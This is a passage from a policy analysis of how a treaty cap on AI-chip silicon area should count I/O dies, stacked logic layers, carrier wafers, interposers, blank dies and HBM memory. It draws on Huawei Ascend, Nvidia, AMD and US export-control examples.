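Nvidia's Rubin, an AI accelerator, also moves I/O off the compute die. In the earlier example of a 650 mm² die with 100 mm² of I/O, a designer who follows Rubin would keep the compute die at 650 mm² instead of shrinking it, and fill the freed space with more of the remaining circuits. This would raise the chip's TPP from 4,000 to about 4,730.

If the cap ignores the I/O die, the counted area is still 650 mm², and the designer gets 18 per cent more computing power from the same allowance. If the cap counts the I/O die, the counted area is 750 mm² and computing power per counted square millimetre rises by only about 2 per cent, so almost all of the advantage comes from the exemption.

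Rubin's die areas are unconfirmed. Wccftech reports a doubtful figure of 728 mm² per compute die. If that is right, Rubin's two compute dies total 1,456 mm², at least 140 mm² less than the B200's, although Rubin is faster. A rule that counted only compute dies would then allow more Rubins than B200s under the same cap.

Huawei seems to have moved its I/O from a separate die in the 2019 Ascend 910 onto the single logic die of the 910B. Between the two generations, Huawei's counted area grew by 46 per cent, from 456 to 666 mm², under a rule that exempts I/O dies, but by 7 per cent, from 624 to 666 mm², under a rule that counts them.

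Huawei's official peak performance per counted square millimetre fell from 0.70 to 0.60 TFLOPS if I/O dies are exempt, but rose from 0.51 to 0.60 if they count. Both directions stay the same after correcting for Huawei's change in how it calculates the peak.

Other changes probably also made the 910B's die larger. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason was that SMIC's process fits fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's, and considered it unlikely that Huawei had enlarged the cores. XPU.pub, however, describes revised cores and more on-chip memory. The comparison therefore shows how sensitive the count is to where the I/O is placed, but not how much area the links take up on the newer die.

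### The process used for I/O dies

How much the planar exclusion in the US definition would exempt in practice depends on the processes that designers choose for their I/O dies.

A process described as "mature" can still be non-planar, so the label is a misleading guide to which dies count. TrendForce's *Huawei's 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) cites a teardown of a Huawei server processor that reportedly combines compute dies from TSMC's 5 nm process with a large SMIC I/O die on "a more mature process, possibly 14nm". A 14 nm process normally has FinFET transistors, which are non-planar, so the I/O die would count under the US definition. The 12 nm I/O die in AMD's EPYC would also count, as would the I/O die in the 2019 Ascend 910. In each case the designer chose an older, cheaper process that is still non-planar.

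The apparent I/O dies of the Ascend 950, which Huawei put into production in 2026, are harder to classify because their process is not public. Xu said that the two versions of the chip, the 950PR and the 950DT, use the same "Ascend 950 Die" with different memory. According to Epoch AI, the accelerator has two compute dies of about 400 mm², made on SMIC's N+3 process. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* covers an examination of that process, which uses fins, so the compute dies are non-planar. Huawei's use of a 14 nm process in a server processor would make a similar choice plausible for the I/O dies, but this is only an analogy.

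AMD's MI300X stacks eight compute dies on top of four I/O dies, which hold links and a large shared cache. TSMC reportedly makes the compute dies on a 5 nm process and the I/O dies on a 6 nm process, which would make all twelve non-planar. The table omits areas for the MI300X and Rubin because the available figures are not firmly confirmed.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | Place of the I/O circuits | Process of the I/O dies | Would the I/O dies count under the US definition? |
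|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | 1 × 456 mm² | Separate die, 168 mm² | Probably 12 or 16 nm (TechInsights) | Yes, if so |
| Ascend 910C | 2 × 666 mm² | Probably on the compute dies | – | – |
| Ascend 950 | 2 × about 400 mm² (Epoch AI) | Apparently separate dies | Not public | Unknown |
| B200 | 2 × 800–858 mm² | On the compute dies | – | – |
| Rubin | 2 | Separate chiplets (Epoch AI) | Not confirmed | Unknown |
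| MI300X | 8 | Four dies underneath the compute dies | Usually given as 6 nm | Yes |

Counting a small amount of I/O silicon in the Ascend 950 would change how it compares with the Ascend 910C. Xu puts a system of 384 910Cs at up to 300 PFLOPS, or about 780 TFLOPS each. At 16 bits that is a TPP of about 12,500, or 9.4 per square millimetre of compute die. The 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, a TPP of 8,000, or about 10 per square millimetre of compute die. If only compute dies count, the 950 therefore provides slightly more TPP under an area cap than the 910C.

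That advantage disappears once more than about 50 mm² of I/O silicon is counted. The I/O die of the 2019 Ascend 910 alone was more than three times that size, so a rule that included I/O dies would very probably make the newer accelerator the less efficient one. The break-even point is approximate, because an error of up to 5 per cent in Epoch AI's figure of 400 mm² could put it anywhere between about 10 and 90 mm².

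### Should I/O dies count?

The main argument for excluding I/O dies is that they do no matrix arithmetic. If the purpose of a cap is to limit computing power, counting their area makes the measure less accurate. A country with slower chips must also link more of them together, so counting I/O dies would raise its total for the links as well as for the extra compute dies. I/O dies also come largely from older production lines, which have more spare capacity than those that make leading-edge compute dies.

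An exemption for I/O dies would be hard to define. The I/O die in AMD's EPYC contains memory controllers and other system components as well as links, and those in the MI300X contain cache that would otherwise take up room on the compute dies. The cap would have to specify how much of this an exempt die may contain. The manufacturing process would also allow a designer to add some arithmetic units, which an inspector could find only by examining the circuits of each design under a microscope. If the cap counted every logic die, an inspector would only need to measure the area of each one.

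Links also add to useful computing power even though they do no arithmetic. Epoch AI says Huawei competes best with Nvidia in larger systems, because fast links keep processors from idling while they wait for data. A cap that counted compute dies but exempted links would encourage countries to spend more on links. Some drafters might accept that, since better links can't make up for missing arithmetic units indefinitely, but an exempt I/O die would still affect what a cluster can do.

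The strongest objection is the one about older production lines, and giving dies made on those lines a lower weight can answer it better than exempting them. The transistor-density weighting in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule for chip factories would count a 16 nm I/O die for much less than a 5 nm compute die of the same size. Moving functions off the compute die would still reduce the counted area, but by less than an exemption would.

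On balance, the case for counting I/O dies toward a cap is stronger than the case for exempting them. An exemption would encourage designers to move more functions onto I/O dies, which they already do for commercial reasons, and no one has proposed a test for exempt dies that an inspector could apply by measuring them.

The planar exemption in the US definition creates a narrower version of the same problem. Most I/O dies whose process is known or reported are non-planar, so the exemption would cover little today, but it would reward designers for going back one more generation, to 28 nm or older. Loh and Swaminathan observe that I/O circuits barely shrink on newer processes, which suggests that designers could move them back while adding little area. The fastest links may need better transistors than these older processes offer, and cache would take up much more room, so designers would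 probably move the simpler links and controllers first.

### Logic stacked on logic

Designers who can't make a package wider can stack dies instead. The more common method connects each die to the one above it with tiny solder balls called microbumps. A newer method, hybrid bonding, fuses the two surfaces and their copper contacts directly. Loh and Swaminathan describe contacts tens of micrometres apart with microbumps and only a few micrometres apart with hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonding's denser connections let a designer split a block of logic between two layers without slowing it down.

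Whether the cap counts footprint area or layer area then makes a large difference. The table shows how many devices a cap of one million mm² would allow under each measure, for three ways of arranging 1,200 mm² of logic in a device.

| Arrangement | Footprint area | Layer area | Devices allowed, footprint count | Devices allowed, layer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dies of 600 mm² side by side | 1,200 mm² | 1,200 mm² | 833 | 833 |
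| Two dies of 600 mm², one on the other | 600 mm² | 1,200 mm² | 1,666 | 833 |
| Three dies of 400 mm² in one stack | 400 mm² | 1,200 mm² | 2,500 | 833 |

Two layers halve the footprint and double the number of devices, but the factories make the same amount of logic silicon. Only counting every layer gives the same result for all three arrangements, and the Bureau also chose to count every level for its own density measure.

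Huawei already measures transistor density by footprint. Epoch AI describes Huawei's LogicFolding technique, which splits logic between vertically stacked layers so that some signals cross a short bond instead of a long wire on the face of the die. Huawei plans to use it first in phone processors, starting in 2026 with a chip partly folded into two layers. The company puts that chip's density at 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 155 million for the previous year's chip.

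If the density of each layer had stayed the same, the second layer would add 54 per cent to the area of the first, and a footprint count would leave out about a third of the chip's logic silicon. Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million transistors per square millimetre, and on the same assumption a footprint count would leave out more than 60 per cent. But Epoch AI notes that denser cells or better wiring could account for part of the 2031 increase, so the missing share might be smaller.

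Huawei's first AI accelerator with LogicFolding, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16 process. Assuming two layers, Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for the process Huawei is likely to use in 2028.

If the cap counted footprint, Nvidia would therefore get nearly four times as many transistors from each counted square millimetre. If it counted every layer, the advantage would be a little under two to one, which is the difference between the factories' processes. A treaty that capped footprint area would let the United States benefit from stacking at least two years before China could do so with its Ascend chips. However, both products are still plans, and their schedules could slip.

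Large dies are also difficult to stack, which limits how soon a footprint loophole could matter. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two 137 mm² phone dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of those made from two 800 mm² dies, before any bonding losses. An AI accelerator also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone processor. Smaller dies avoid part of the yield problem, and a designer can build a large accelerator from many of them, as with the compute dies of the MI300X.

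The MI300X's compute dies lie on top of its I/O dies, so the footprint of its logic is essentially the area of the I/O dies. The compute dies add nothing to that count, although they do all the arithmetic. If a cap combined a footprint count with an exemption for I/O dies, the drafters would need to specify which layer supplies the counted area. A rule that adds up the areas of the logic layers avoids this problem.

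The two layers can also be made on different processes. Epoch AI notes that AMD's MI450X puts a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class base die. If a cap gives more weight to denser processes, it has to weight each layer separately. Averaging over the whole stack would give designers a reason to put a cheap layer under a leading-edge compute layer.

Cache is the other kind of silicon that designers already stack on processors. AMD bonds an SRAM die on top of some of its server and desktop processors, which triples the largest cache on the chip. The Bureau's answers leave it unclear whether such a die counts, because it resembles both on-die SRAM, which counts, and HBM, which does not. A cap should count it because it is made on a logic process, and because moving cache to the upper die frees space for arithmetic on the lower one, just as moving I/O does.

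Huawei reports that its folded phone processor runs at a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed and uses 41 per cent less power. The same area of silicon would therefore do somewhat more work stacked than side by side, and counting every layer under the cap would not remove this advantage. These are the company's own figures for a small chip, and heat could reduce or cancel the gain in a large accelerator.

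As with memory stacks, an inspector counting layers of logic would have to cut a sample open or rely on the maker's files. Commercial laboratories can do the cutting. SemiAnalysis opened one in 2026 and first took apart a Huawei phone processor to study SMIC's newest process. For logic, inspectors would need to cut open one sample of each new design, not of each shipment, because a maker can't add or remove a layer without redesigning the chip.

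### Carrier wafers without transistors

A stack may also include silicon that has no circuits. Epoch AI explains that manufacturers glue a wafer to a plain supporting wafer, called a carrier, so that the thinned wafer survives being ground to about 50 micrometres. When they remove the carrier afterwards, it is not in the package or in a count of finished dies.

Some carriers stay in the product. TSMC's A16 process brings power to the transistors from the back of the die. Manufacturers generally expose the back by turning the finished wafer over, bonding it to a carrier and removing most of the original silicon behind the transistors. The carrier then serves as the body of the die. If a layer count included every piece of silicon, an unstacked 600 mm² die of this kind would count as 1,200 mm², and a stack of two such dies with one carrier would count as 1,800 mm².

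The extra 600 mm² would add no circuitry to either device. An ordinary die also consists mostly of inert silicon beneath a thin layer of transistors, and the carrier only replaces silicon that the manufacturer removed. Counting the carrier would penalise designers for how they deliver power. The sensible rule for a stack is to count only the layers that contain transistors. A cap expressed in wafers would likewise need to count only the wafers on which a factory makes transistors.

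The exemption must cover only silicon with no transistors at all. The US definition exempts every layer without non-planar transistors, which would let a designer build planar logic into the carrier and bond it directly to the compute die. The carrier would be a working part of the processor but add nothing to the counted area. Inspectors could check for transistors in the carrier while counting the layers, since a cross-section of one sample would show them.

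## Interposers, silicon bridges and blank dies

A silicon interposer can be the largest piece of silicon in a package. If a cap counts the interposer's full area, two accelerators with identical compute dies can have very different totals because their makers connected the dies differently.

### How manufacturers make an interposer

A factory makes a logic die by building transistors in the silicon and then adding layers of metal wiring on top. Most silicon interposers, including Occamy's, are passive and need only the wiring. *PlaceIT* (2025), a paper on arranging chiplets, calls an interposer that also has transistors "active". An interposer's wiring is coarse compared with a modern logic die's, so an older process is good enough.

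The interposer must also pass power and signals down to the package substrate. The manufacturer etches holes into the silicon, coats them with a thin layer of metal and fills them with copper by electroplating. These copper columns are called through-silicon vias. *Technologies for 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (2008) shows one 15 micrometres wide.

A full interposer carries power and signals to every die on it, so it has to extend under all of them. Yole Group, a market research firm, dismantled Nvidia's A100 accelerator and found a single silicon interposer as large as the area the components occupy.

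### Full interposers and bridges

Yole Group compared the A100 with AMD's MI210, which has four small silicon bridges instead of a silicon interposer. Each bridge lies partly under the processor and partly under one HBM stack. Moulding material fills the remaining space, and copper posts through it connect the parts to the substrate.

The interposer makes up over 25 per cent of the A100's total silicon area, while the bridges make up less than 5 per cent of the MI210's. These totals appear to include every DRAM layer. The A100 has almost 1.5 times as much silicon as the MI210 in total, but less than 1.2 times as much excluding the interposer and bridges.

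Silicon's main technical advantage as a wiring layer is that it expands with heat at the same rate as the dies above it, so the connections between them can be very close together, according to *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplet systems. Organic materials lose less of the signal but need wider spacing.

### The arrangement attributed to the Ascend 910C

No public teardown appears to confirm Heim's account that the 910C's two compute dies sit on separate silicon interposers joined through the substrate. The published reports all repeat his post on X, with increasing certainty. Zuhair, a reporter for Wccftech, wrote that Huawei "is expected to" use this arrangement. TrendForce's *Huawei's Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China's AI Race Heats Up* (2025) cited Wccftech and dropped the "expected". Open Source Linux also presents the arrangement as fact and adds an estimate that the link between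 the dies has 10 to 20 times less bandwidth than Nvidia's packaging.

*StrataCL* reports 540 gigabytes a second for this link, which would be consistent with a connection through the substrate, but a slow link could have other causes. TechInsights has analysed the packaging of both the 910B and the 910C and may know the answer, but its findings are not public. The two interposers are therefore likely but unconfirmed.

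This uncertainty matters only if the cap counts interposers. A single large interposer would have about the same area as two smaller ones, but a design with bridges would have far less.

### The same compute dies in four packages

Suppose an accelerator similar to the B200 has two 800 mm² compute dies and eight 110 mm² HBM stacks. Together they cover 2,480 mm², so a full silicon interposer must be at least that large.

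If the version with bridges has one bridge between the compute dies and one for each HBM stack, it has nine in total. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel joined two reticle-size dies in a test package with a single bridge of 3 by 18 mm, or 54 mm². Nine bridges of that size total 486 mm², just under 5 per cent of the package's silicon if every memory layer counts. That share is in line with Yole Group's figure for the MI210.

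The table shows the counted area if a cap includes the compute dies and any silicon beneath them but leaves out memory.

| Packaging | Silicon under the dies | Counted area | Accelerators under a cap of one million mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full silicon interposer | 2,480 mm² | 4,080 mm² | 245 |
| Two silicon interposers joined through the substrate | 2,480 mm² | 4,080 mm² | 245 |
| Organic interposer with nine silicon bridges | 486 mm² | 2,086 mm² | 479 |
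| Organic interposer without silicon | 0 | 1,600 mm² | 625 |

The compute dies are the same in every row. A maker that switched from a full interposer to bridges could build almost twice as many accelerators under the cap without giving up any arithmetic units. The two-interposer arrangement has the same counted area as the full interposer but a slower link between the dies.

The last row already has a commercial counterpart. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* describes a desktop chip whose two dies are connected using CoWoS-R, a TSMC packaging method that uses thin wiring layers instead of a silicon interposer. Nvidia lists the link's bandwidth as up to about 600 gigabytes a second, slightly more than that of the link inside the 910C. But a desktop chip is weak evidence that this method could replace silicon in a large accelerator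 with eight HBM stacks.

### The case for counting interposers

The best reason to count interposers is that they limit package size. Epoch AI explains that the interposer determines how much silicon fits in one package, where the links are fastest.

TSMC states the size of its CoWoS packages in multiples of the reticle field. TSMC (2026) announced that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planned a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. The table adds the 2027 step and the other memory figures from Tom's Hardware, and converts the multiples to areas at 858 mm² per reticle.

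| Size in reticles | Planned production | Approximate area | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Already in production | 4,700 mm² | Up to 12 |
| 9.5 | 2027 | 8,150 mm² | 12 |
| 14 | 2028 | 12,000 mm² | 20 |
| More than 14 | 2029 | More than 12,000 mm² | Up to 24 |
| 40 (SoW-X, a system the size of a wafer) | 2029 | 34,300 mm² | Not given |

The B200's parts would need about three reticles, so the 2028 package would have nearly five times the room.

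Packaging capacity can also be scarce. Asia Times described TSMC's CoWoS lines as a bottleneck that had limited supply of the latest Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors. The bottleneck is easing, though. The Tribune reports that TSMC expects its CoWoS and 3D-stacking capacity to grow by more than 80 per cent a year through 2027, and TrendForce (2026) reports yields above 98 per cent for the 5.5-reticle package.

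### Why interposer silicon is a poor measure of packaging

The reticle multiples describe the outline of the interposer, which may contain little silicon. The B200, which TechInsights identified as the first commercial product with the bridge-based CoWoS-L, uses TSMC's CoWoS capacity but would add very little interposer silicon to a count. Drafters who want to limit package size would do better to cap the outline itself, regardless of the interposer's material. Makers could still respond by linking more packages together, as Huawei already does.

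Packaging shortages also mainly affect TSMC's customers. Asia Times notes that China has sophisticated packaging technology and that US sanctions have affected this part of its industry much less than wafer production. Rationing packaging by counting interposers under a treaty would therefore probably not limit Huawei's output.

A passive interposer also costs much less than its area suggests. *Monad* (2023), a paper on designing accelerators from chiplets, modelled three chips of 331 mm² on a passive interposer. The interposer would have to be about as large as the three chips together, or about half of the total silicon, but it accounted for just over 15 per cent of the fabrication cost.

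Counting interposers would also penalise designs that may soon disappear. TrendForce reports that Huawei's four-chiplet patent appears to describe links that resemble bridges. If Huawei adopts them, most of the penalty would go away without any reduction in computing power.

An area-based cap should exclude passive interposers and passive bridges, because they do no arithmetic and makers can replace most of their silicon with organic material.

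### Interposers with transistors or capacitors

The exemption should not cover active interposers. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021), a computer security paper, lists network routers, voltage regulators and sensors among the devices they can contain. Their transistors can also boost signals along the way, so links can be any length, whereas *PlaceIT* gives a range of only 2 to 4 mm for passive interposers.

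Designers can also move whole functions below the compute dies. AMD's MI300X has I/O dies there, and in 2019 Huawei presented a design for a future accelerator with SRAM dies between the interposer and the compute dies. If a cap exempted anything called an interposer, designers could label such layers interposers and move more functions into them.

The simplest test is whether the layer has any transistors. This can be harsh, because a few voltage regulators would bring a 2,500 mm² interposer into the count. Moyer's *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically* describes Passage, an interposer that carries data as light and has its optical parts and supporting circuits on one piece of silicon spanning several reticle fields. Counting even two full fields would add 1,716 mm², as much as the largest possible estimate for the B200's two compute dies.

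Counting only the areas that contain transistors would be fairer, but inspectors would then have to map blocks inside each die, which the US export rules avoid requiring for SRAM. Weighting area by transistor density, as for I/O dies, is more practical, because an active interposer made on an old process would count for only a small fraction of its area. A designer could also keep the interposer from counting at all by leaving it passive and putting the regulators on a small separate die.

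Some interposers include capacitors to steady the power supply. A capacitor stores charge but cannot switch a signal, so an interposer with capacitors and no transistors should remain exempt. It is unclear whether the eight small dies on AMD's Venice processor are structural silicon or capacitors, but neither would count under the same test.

### Blank dies in the 2019 Ascend 910

Huawei's Hot Chips presentation *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu et al., 2019) listed every die in the first Ascend 910 package. There are eight, counting each HBM stack as one.

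| Part | Number | Area of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitruvian compute die | 1 | 456 mm² | 456 mm² |
| Nimbus I/O die | 1 | 168 mm² | 168 mm² |
| HBM stack, footprint | 4 | 96 mm² | 384 mm² |
| Dummy die | 2 | 110 mm² | 220 mm² |
| **Total** | **8** | | **1,228 mm²** |

The two dummy dies make up 18 per cent of Huawei's total, and each is larger than an HBM stack. The total excludes the interposer and counts each memory stack once, however many layers it has.

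ServeTheHome's *Huawei Ascend 910 Provides a NVIDIA AI Training Alternative* objected to counting the dummy dies and called the device "a 1028mm2 solution", but the correct figure without them is 1,008 mm².

When Liao and colleagues at Huawei compared the Ascend 910 with Nvidia's V100, they used a much smaller area for the Ascend, 182.4 mm², which covers only its 32 AI cores at 5.7 mm² each. They counted 416 mm² for the V100, about half of its 815 mm² die. On those figures, the Ascend had almost five times the V100's performance per square millimetre. Counting both of the Ascend's logic dies and the whole V100 die reduces the advantage to about 2.8 times. A cap would give makers a similar reason to argue for a narrow count, so the treaty text has to settle the counting rule before anyone reports a total.

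Blank dies should be exempt from a cap. Counting them would add 220 mm² to the Ascend 910's total for silicon that does no computing, and designers could probably avoid this by using another filler material. Unlike an exemption for I/O dies, this one would not give designers a place to put extra circuits, provided inspectors check for transistors.

A blank die can occupy a place that later holds working silicon. Yole Group found a filler die in the A100 where Nvidia had left room for a sixth HBM stack. Replacing the filler with memory would leave the logic area unchanged, so it would affect the counted area only under a cap that includes HBM. Under such a cap, inspectors would need to establish which of the six positions held memory.

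## Memory stacks and their base dies

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) contains most of the silicon in a modern accelerator. If a cap counts every layer of the B200's memory, the memory adds about 7,900 mm² to the 1,600 to 1,716 mm² of compute dies. Decisions about I/O dies, interposers and blank dies each change the total by less.

### Inside an HBM stack

In an HBM stack, through-silicon vias like those in an interposer carry signals between the base die and the DRAM dies above it, and microbumps join each die to the next. HBM is fast because it uses thousands of wires at once. Epoch AI explains that memory and compute dies share an interposer because no circuit board could hold that many connections.

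If every layer has the 110 mm² footprint of an HBM3E stack, eight stacks of eight DRAM dies contain 7,040 mm² of DRAM, and their eight base dies add another 880 mm². The stacks cover only 880 mm² of the package.

The table repeats the calculation with the published stack sizes for three generations.

| Generation | Outline of one stack | Source of the outline | DRAM layers | Layer area of one stack, with base die | Layer area of eight stacks |
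|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E (Ascend 910C) | 85–110 mm² | Tom's Hardware; ServeTheHome | 8 | 765–990 mm² | 6,120–7,920 mm² |
| HBM3E (B200) | 110 mm² | ServeTheHome | 8 | 990 mm² | 7,920 mm² |
| HBM4 | 136 mm² | ServeTheHome | 12 (assumed) | 1,773 mm² | 14,200 mm² |

These sizes are the outlines of whole stacks. Reliable areas for the individual DRAM dies are hard to find for any of the three generations, and the dies may be somewhat smaller than the outline. Even if the B200's DRAM dies were 20 per cent smaller than 110 mm², they would total more than 5,600 mm², over three times the area of the compute dies.

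### Four ways to treat memory

A cap can leave memory out, count its footprint area, count its layer area, or limit memory separately from logic. The table shows how each choice affects the B200's total and how designers would probably respond.

| Treatment | Area that the B200's memory adds | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave memory out | 0 | Use as much memory as the maker can buy |
| Count footprint area | 880 mm² | Build taller stacks |
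| Count layer area | 7,920 mm² | Use less memory, or denser DRAM |
| Limit memory separately | 0, but the memory uses up a second allowance | Depends on whether the limit is on stacks, capacity or bandwidth |

Counting footprint area would do little to limit how much memory a country uses. Epoch AI reports that memory makers have 20-layer stacks on their roadmaps. A 20-layer stack with the same footprint as today's 8-layer stacks would hold two and a half times as many DRAM dies but count no more toward the cap.

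Counting layer area would penalise memory capacity, even where the extra capacity makes the accelerator no faster. Huawei lists its Ascend 950DT with either 96 or 144 GB of memory, both with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that both versions have four stacks, with eight DRAM layers per stack in the smaller version and twelve in the larger. At 110 mm² for each DRAM layer and base die, the memory would add 3,960 mm² to the smaller version and 5,720 mm² to the larger. The compute dies in each version total only about 800 mm². Ignoring any I/O dies, a cap of one million square millimetres would allow 210 of the smaller version or 153 of the larger, although their peak performance is the same.

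Counting the area of every DRAM layer would also penalise countries with older DRAM. The 910C and the B200 both have eight stacks of mostly eight DRAM layers, so their memory would add about the same area, but the 910C has 128 GB and the B200 has 192 GB.

The simplest argument for leaving memory out is that DRAM does no arithmetic. Its area also can't be compared with logic area, because a DRAM die consists mainly of storage cells, each with one transistor and one capacitor. Weighting area by transistor density works reasonably well for I/O dies but not for memory. At one transistor per bit, the B200's 192 GB of memory contains over 1.5 trillion transistors, more than seven times the 208 billion in its compute dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided this problem by counting transistors only in logic dies.

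Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same factories. Epoch AI calculates from SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will use 8.6 per cent of its DRAM wafer capacity for HBM in 2026 and 20 per cent in 2028. A cap on DRAM wafers would therefore mostly restrict memory for phones and computers, unless inspectors could tell which wafers were for HBM.

### HBM and Huawei's output in 2026

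The main argument for counting memory is that it can be scarcer than compute dies. Epoch AI concludes that HBM supply is what limits Huawei's production of AI accelerators in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units that year, in four groups based on the source of their memory.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 (median estimate) | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Memory that is probably not HBM |
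| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The figure for the 910C starts with a stockpile of about 13 million 16 GB stacks, which Chinese companies bought before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent went to Huawei, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Epoch AI assumes one package in five fails, so making these chips used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 because it assumes Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved part of the stockpile.

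The smuggling estimates are the least certain. Two Samsung distributors had unusually high revenue, and Epoch AI treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per GB. It then assumed that 80 per cent of that memory reached Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative and advises treating it as a scenario.

For Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT's production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which it takes to be a tenth as large as CXMT's. It also assumes that CXMT reaches these rates only at the end of each year, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Without these two timing assumptions, Chinese-made HBM could supply close to a million 950DTs in 2026 instead of 240,000.

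The total of 1.5 million units agrees with Huawei's own expectation, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The report supports the total but not the claim that HBM limits it. Better evidence for that claim is Huawei's decision to make two versions of the Ascend 950, only one of which appears to need HBM.

Epoch AI expects this limit to ease. Its median estimate is that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times, so Huawei's weaker chips account for more of the gap. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit, and notes that its figures would be upper bounds if packaging or logic dies ran short first. The HBM shortage may last three years, so it would be a poor basis for the terms of a ten-year cap.

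Memory also limits what a finished accelerator can do. A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that mostly needs arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode, and rereads its weights and stored intermediate results for each piece. Decode therefore depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the accelerator can read its memory.

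Which accelerator looks better can depend on whether a buyer needs computing power or memory bandwidth. Epoch AI compares the 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, with Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, at about $40,000. The B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

A cap that leaves out memory does not reflect differences in memory speed. The 950PR and the 950DT use the same compute die, so that die counts equally against the cap in both, although the 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast.

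### The US limit on HBM sold separately

The US Bureau of Industry and Security leaves HBM out of the die area it uses to calculate an accelerator's performance density, but since December 2024 it has controlled exports of HBM stacks sold on their own. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) justified the control on the grounds that processors cannot reach their full speed unless memory keeps pace, and that Chinese-designed AI chips rely on imported HBM.

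Paragraph .c of entry 3A090 covers any HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated as the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. If a stack comes in its own package, the exporter uses the area of the package instead. The paragraph also covers DRAM above the same threshold that does not follow the industry standard for HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

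The table applies the test to the memory stacks in Huawei's and Nvidia's accelerators, using Epoch AI's bandwidth figures. Stacks inside a finished accelerator are exempt, so the results show only how these stacks would rate on their own.

| Accelerator | Total bandwidth | Stacks | Bandwidth of one stack | Memory bandwidth density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 8 | 400 GB/s | 3.6–4.7 |
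| Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 4 | 1,000 GB/s | about 9 if a stack covers 110 mm² |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 8 | 1,000 GB/s | about 9 |

The Bureau also created a licence exception for HBM below 3.3, the part of the range it considers less sensitive. The exception lets companies based in the United States or allied countries ship this memory to packaging plants under similar ownership, including plants in China, as long as they track every stack. The older memory in the 910C is slightly too fast to qualify.

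The Bureau chose bandwidth density over bandwidth alone so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Performance density serves the same purpose for compute dies. Adding area lowers both measures, so a stack with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s would fall below the threshold in a package larger than 500 mm². Nobody appears to sell HBM this way. An area cap would not have this weakness because the extra area would count toward the cap.

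Paragraph .c does not apply to packages that contain both HBM and logic and whose main function is processing. The Bureau explained that paragraphs .a and .b already cover the finished accelerator, so the memory inside it does not need a second control. That reasoning supports leaving memory out of an area cap only if something else limits the accelerator's performance, and a cap on compute dies limits arithmetic but not bandwidth.

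### The US limits on DRAM factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security separately restricts what companies may supply to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" integrated circuits. Until December 2024, DRAM qualified as advanced-node if its manufacturing process was labelled 18 nm half-pitch or less, where half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines in the memory array. The Bureau found that factories could store far more per square millimetre without meeting that threshold, by redesigning the cells or stacking the dies. The old definition also did not cover HBM.

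The current definition has three measurable limits, and a DRAM chip that exceeds any one of them counts as advanced:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres
- more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias in a die

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the first two thresholds at 0.0019 and 0.288 in December 2024, based on an industry roadmap's theoretical model of an 18 nm process. It then compared those numbers with the DRAM that companies actually sold as 18 nm and found that the real cells were larger. In January 2025 it changed both thresholds to their present values, which cover more factories. The mismatch shows that process labels are unreliable, and a cap that gave different processes different weights would have the same problem.

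The Bureau calculates a stack's memory density by dividing its total capacity by its footprint. A 16 GB stack of HBM2E holds 128 gigabits on 110 mm² or less, so its density is at least 1.16 gigabits per square millimetre, nearly six times the limit. One of its eight DRAM dies, with 16 gigabits on the same area, would have a density of 0.15, which is below the limit. The limit on vias probably exists to cover such dies before anyone stacks them, since ordinary DRAM does not need thousands of vias.

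The Bureau counts every level of a logic stack but only the footprint of a memory stack, so stacked memory scores high. An area cap that used the same footprint rule for memory would reward stacking.

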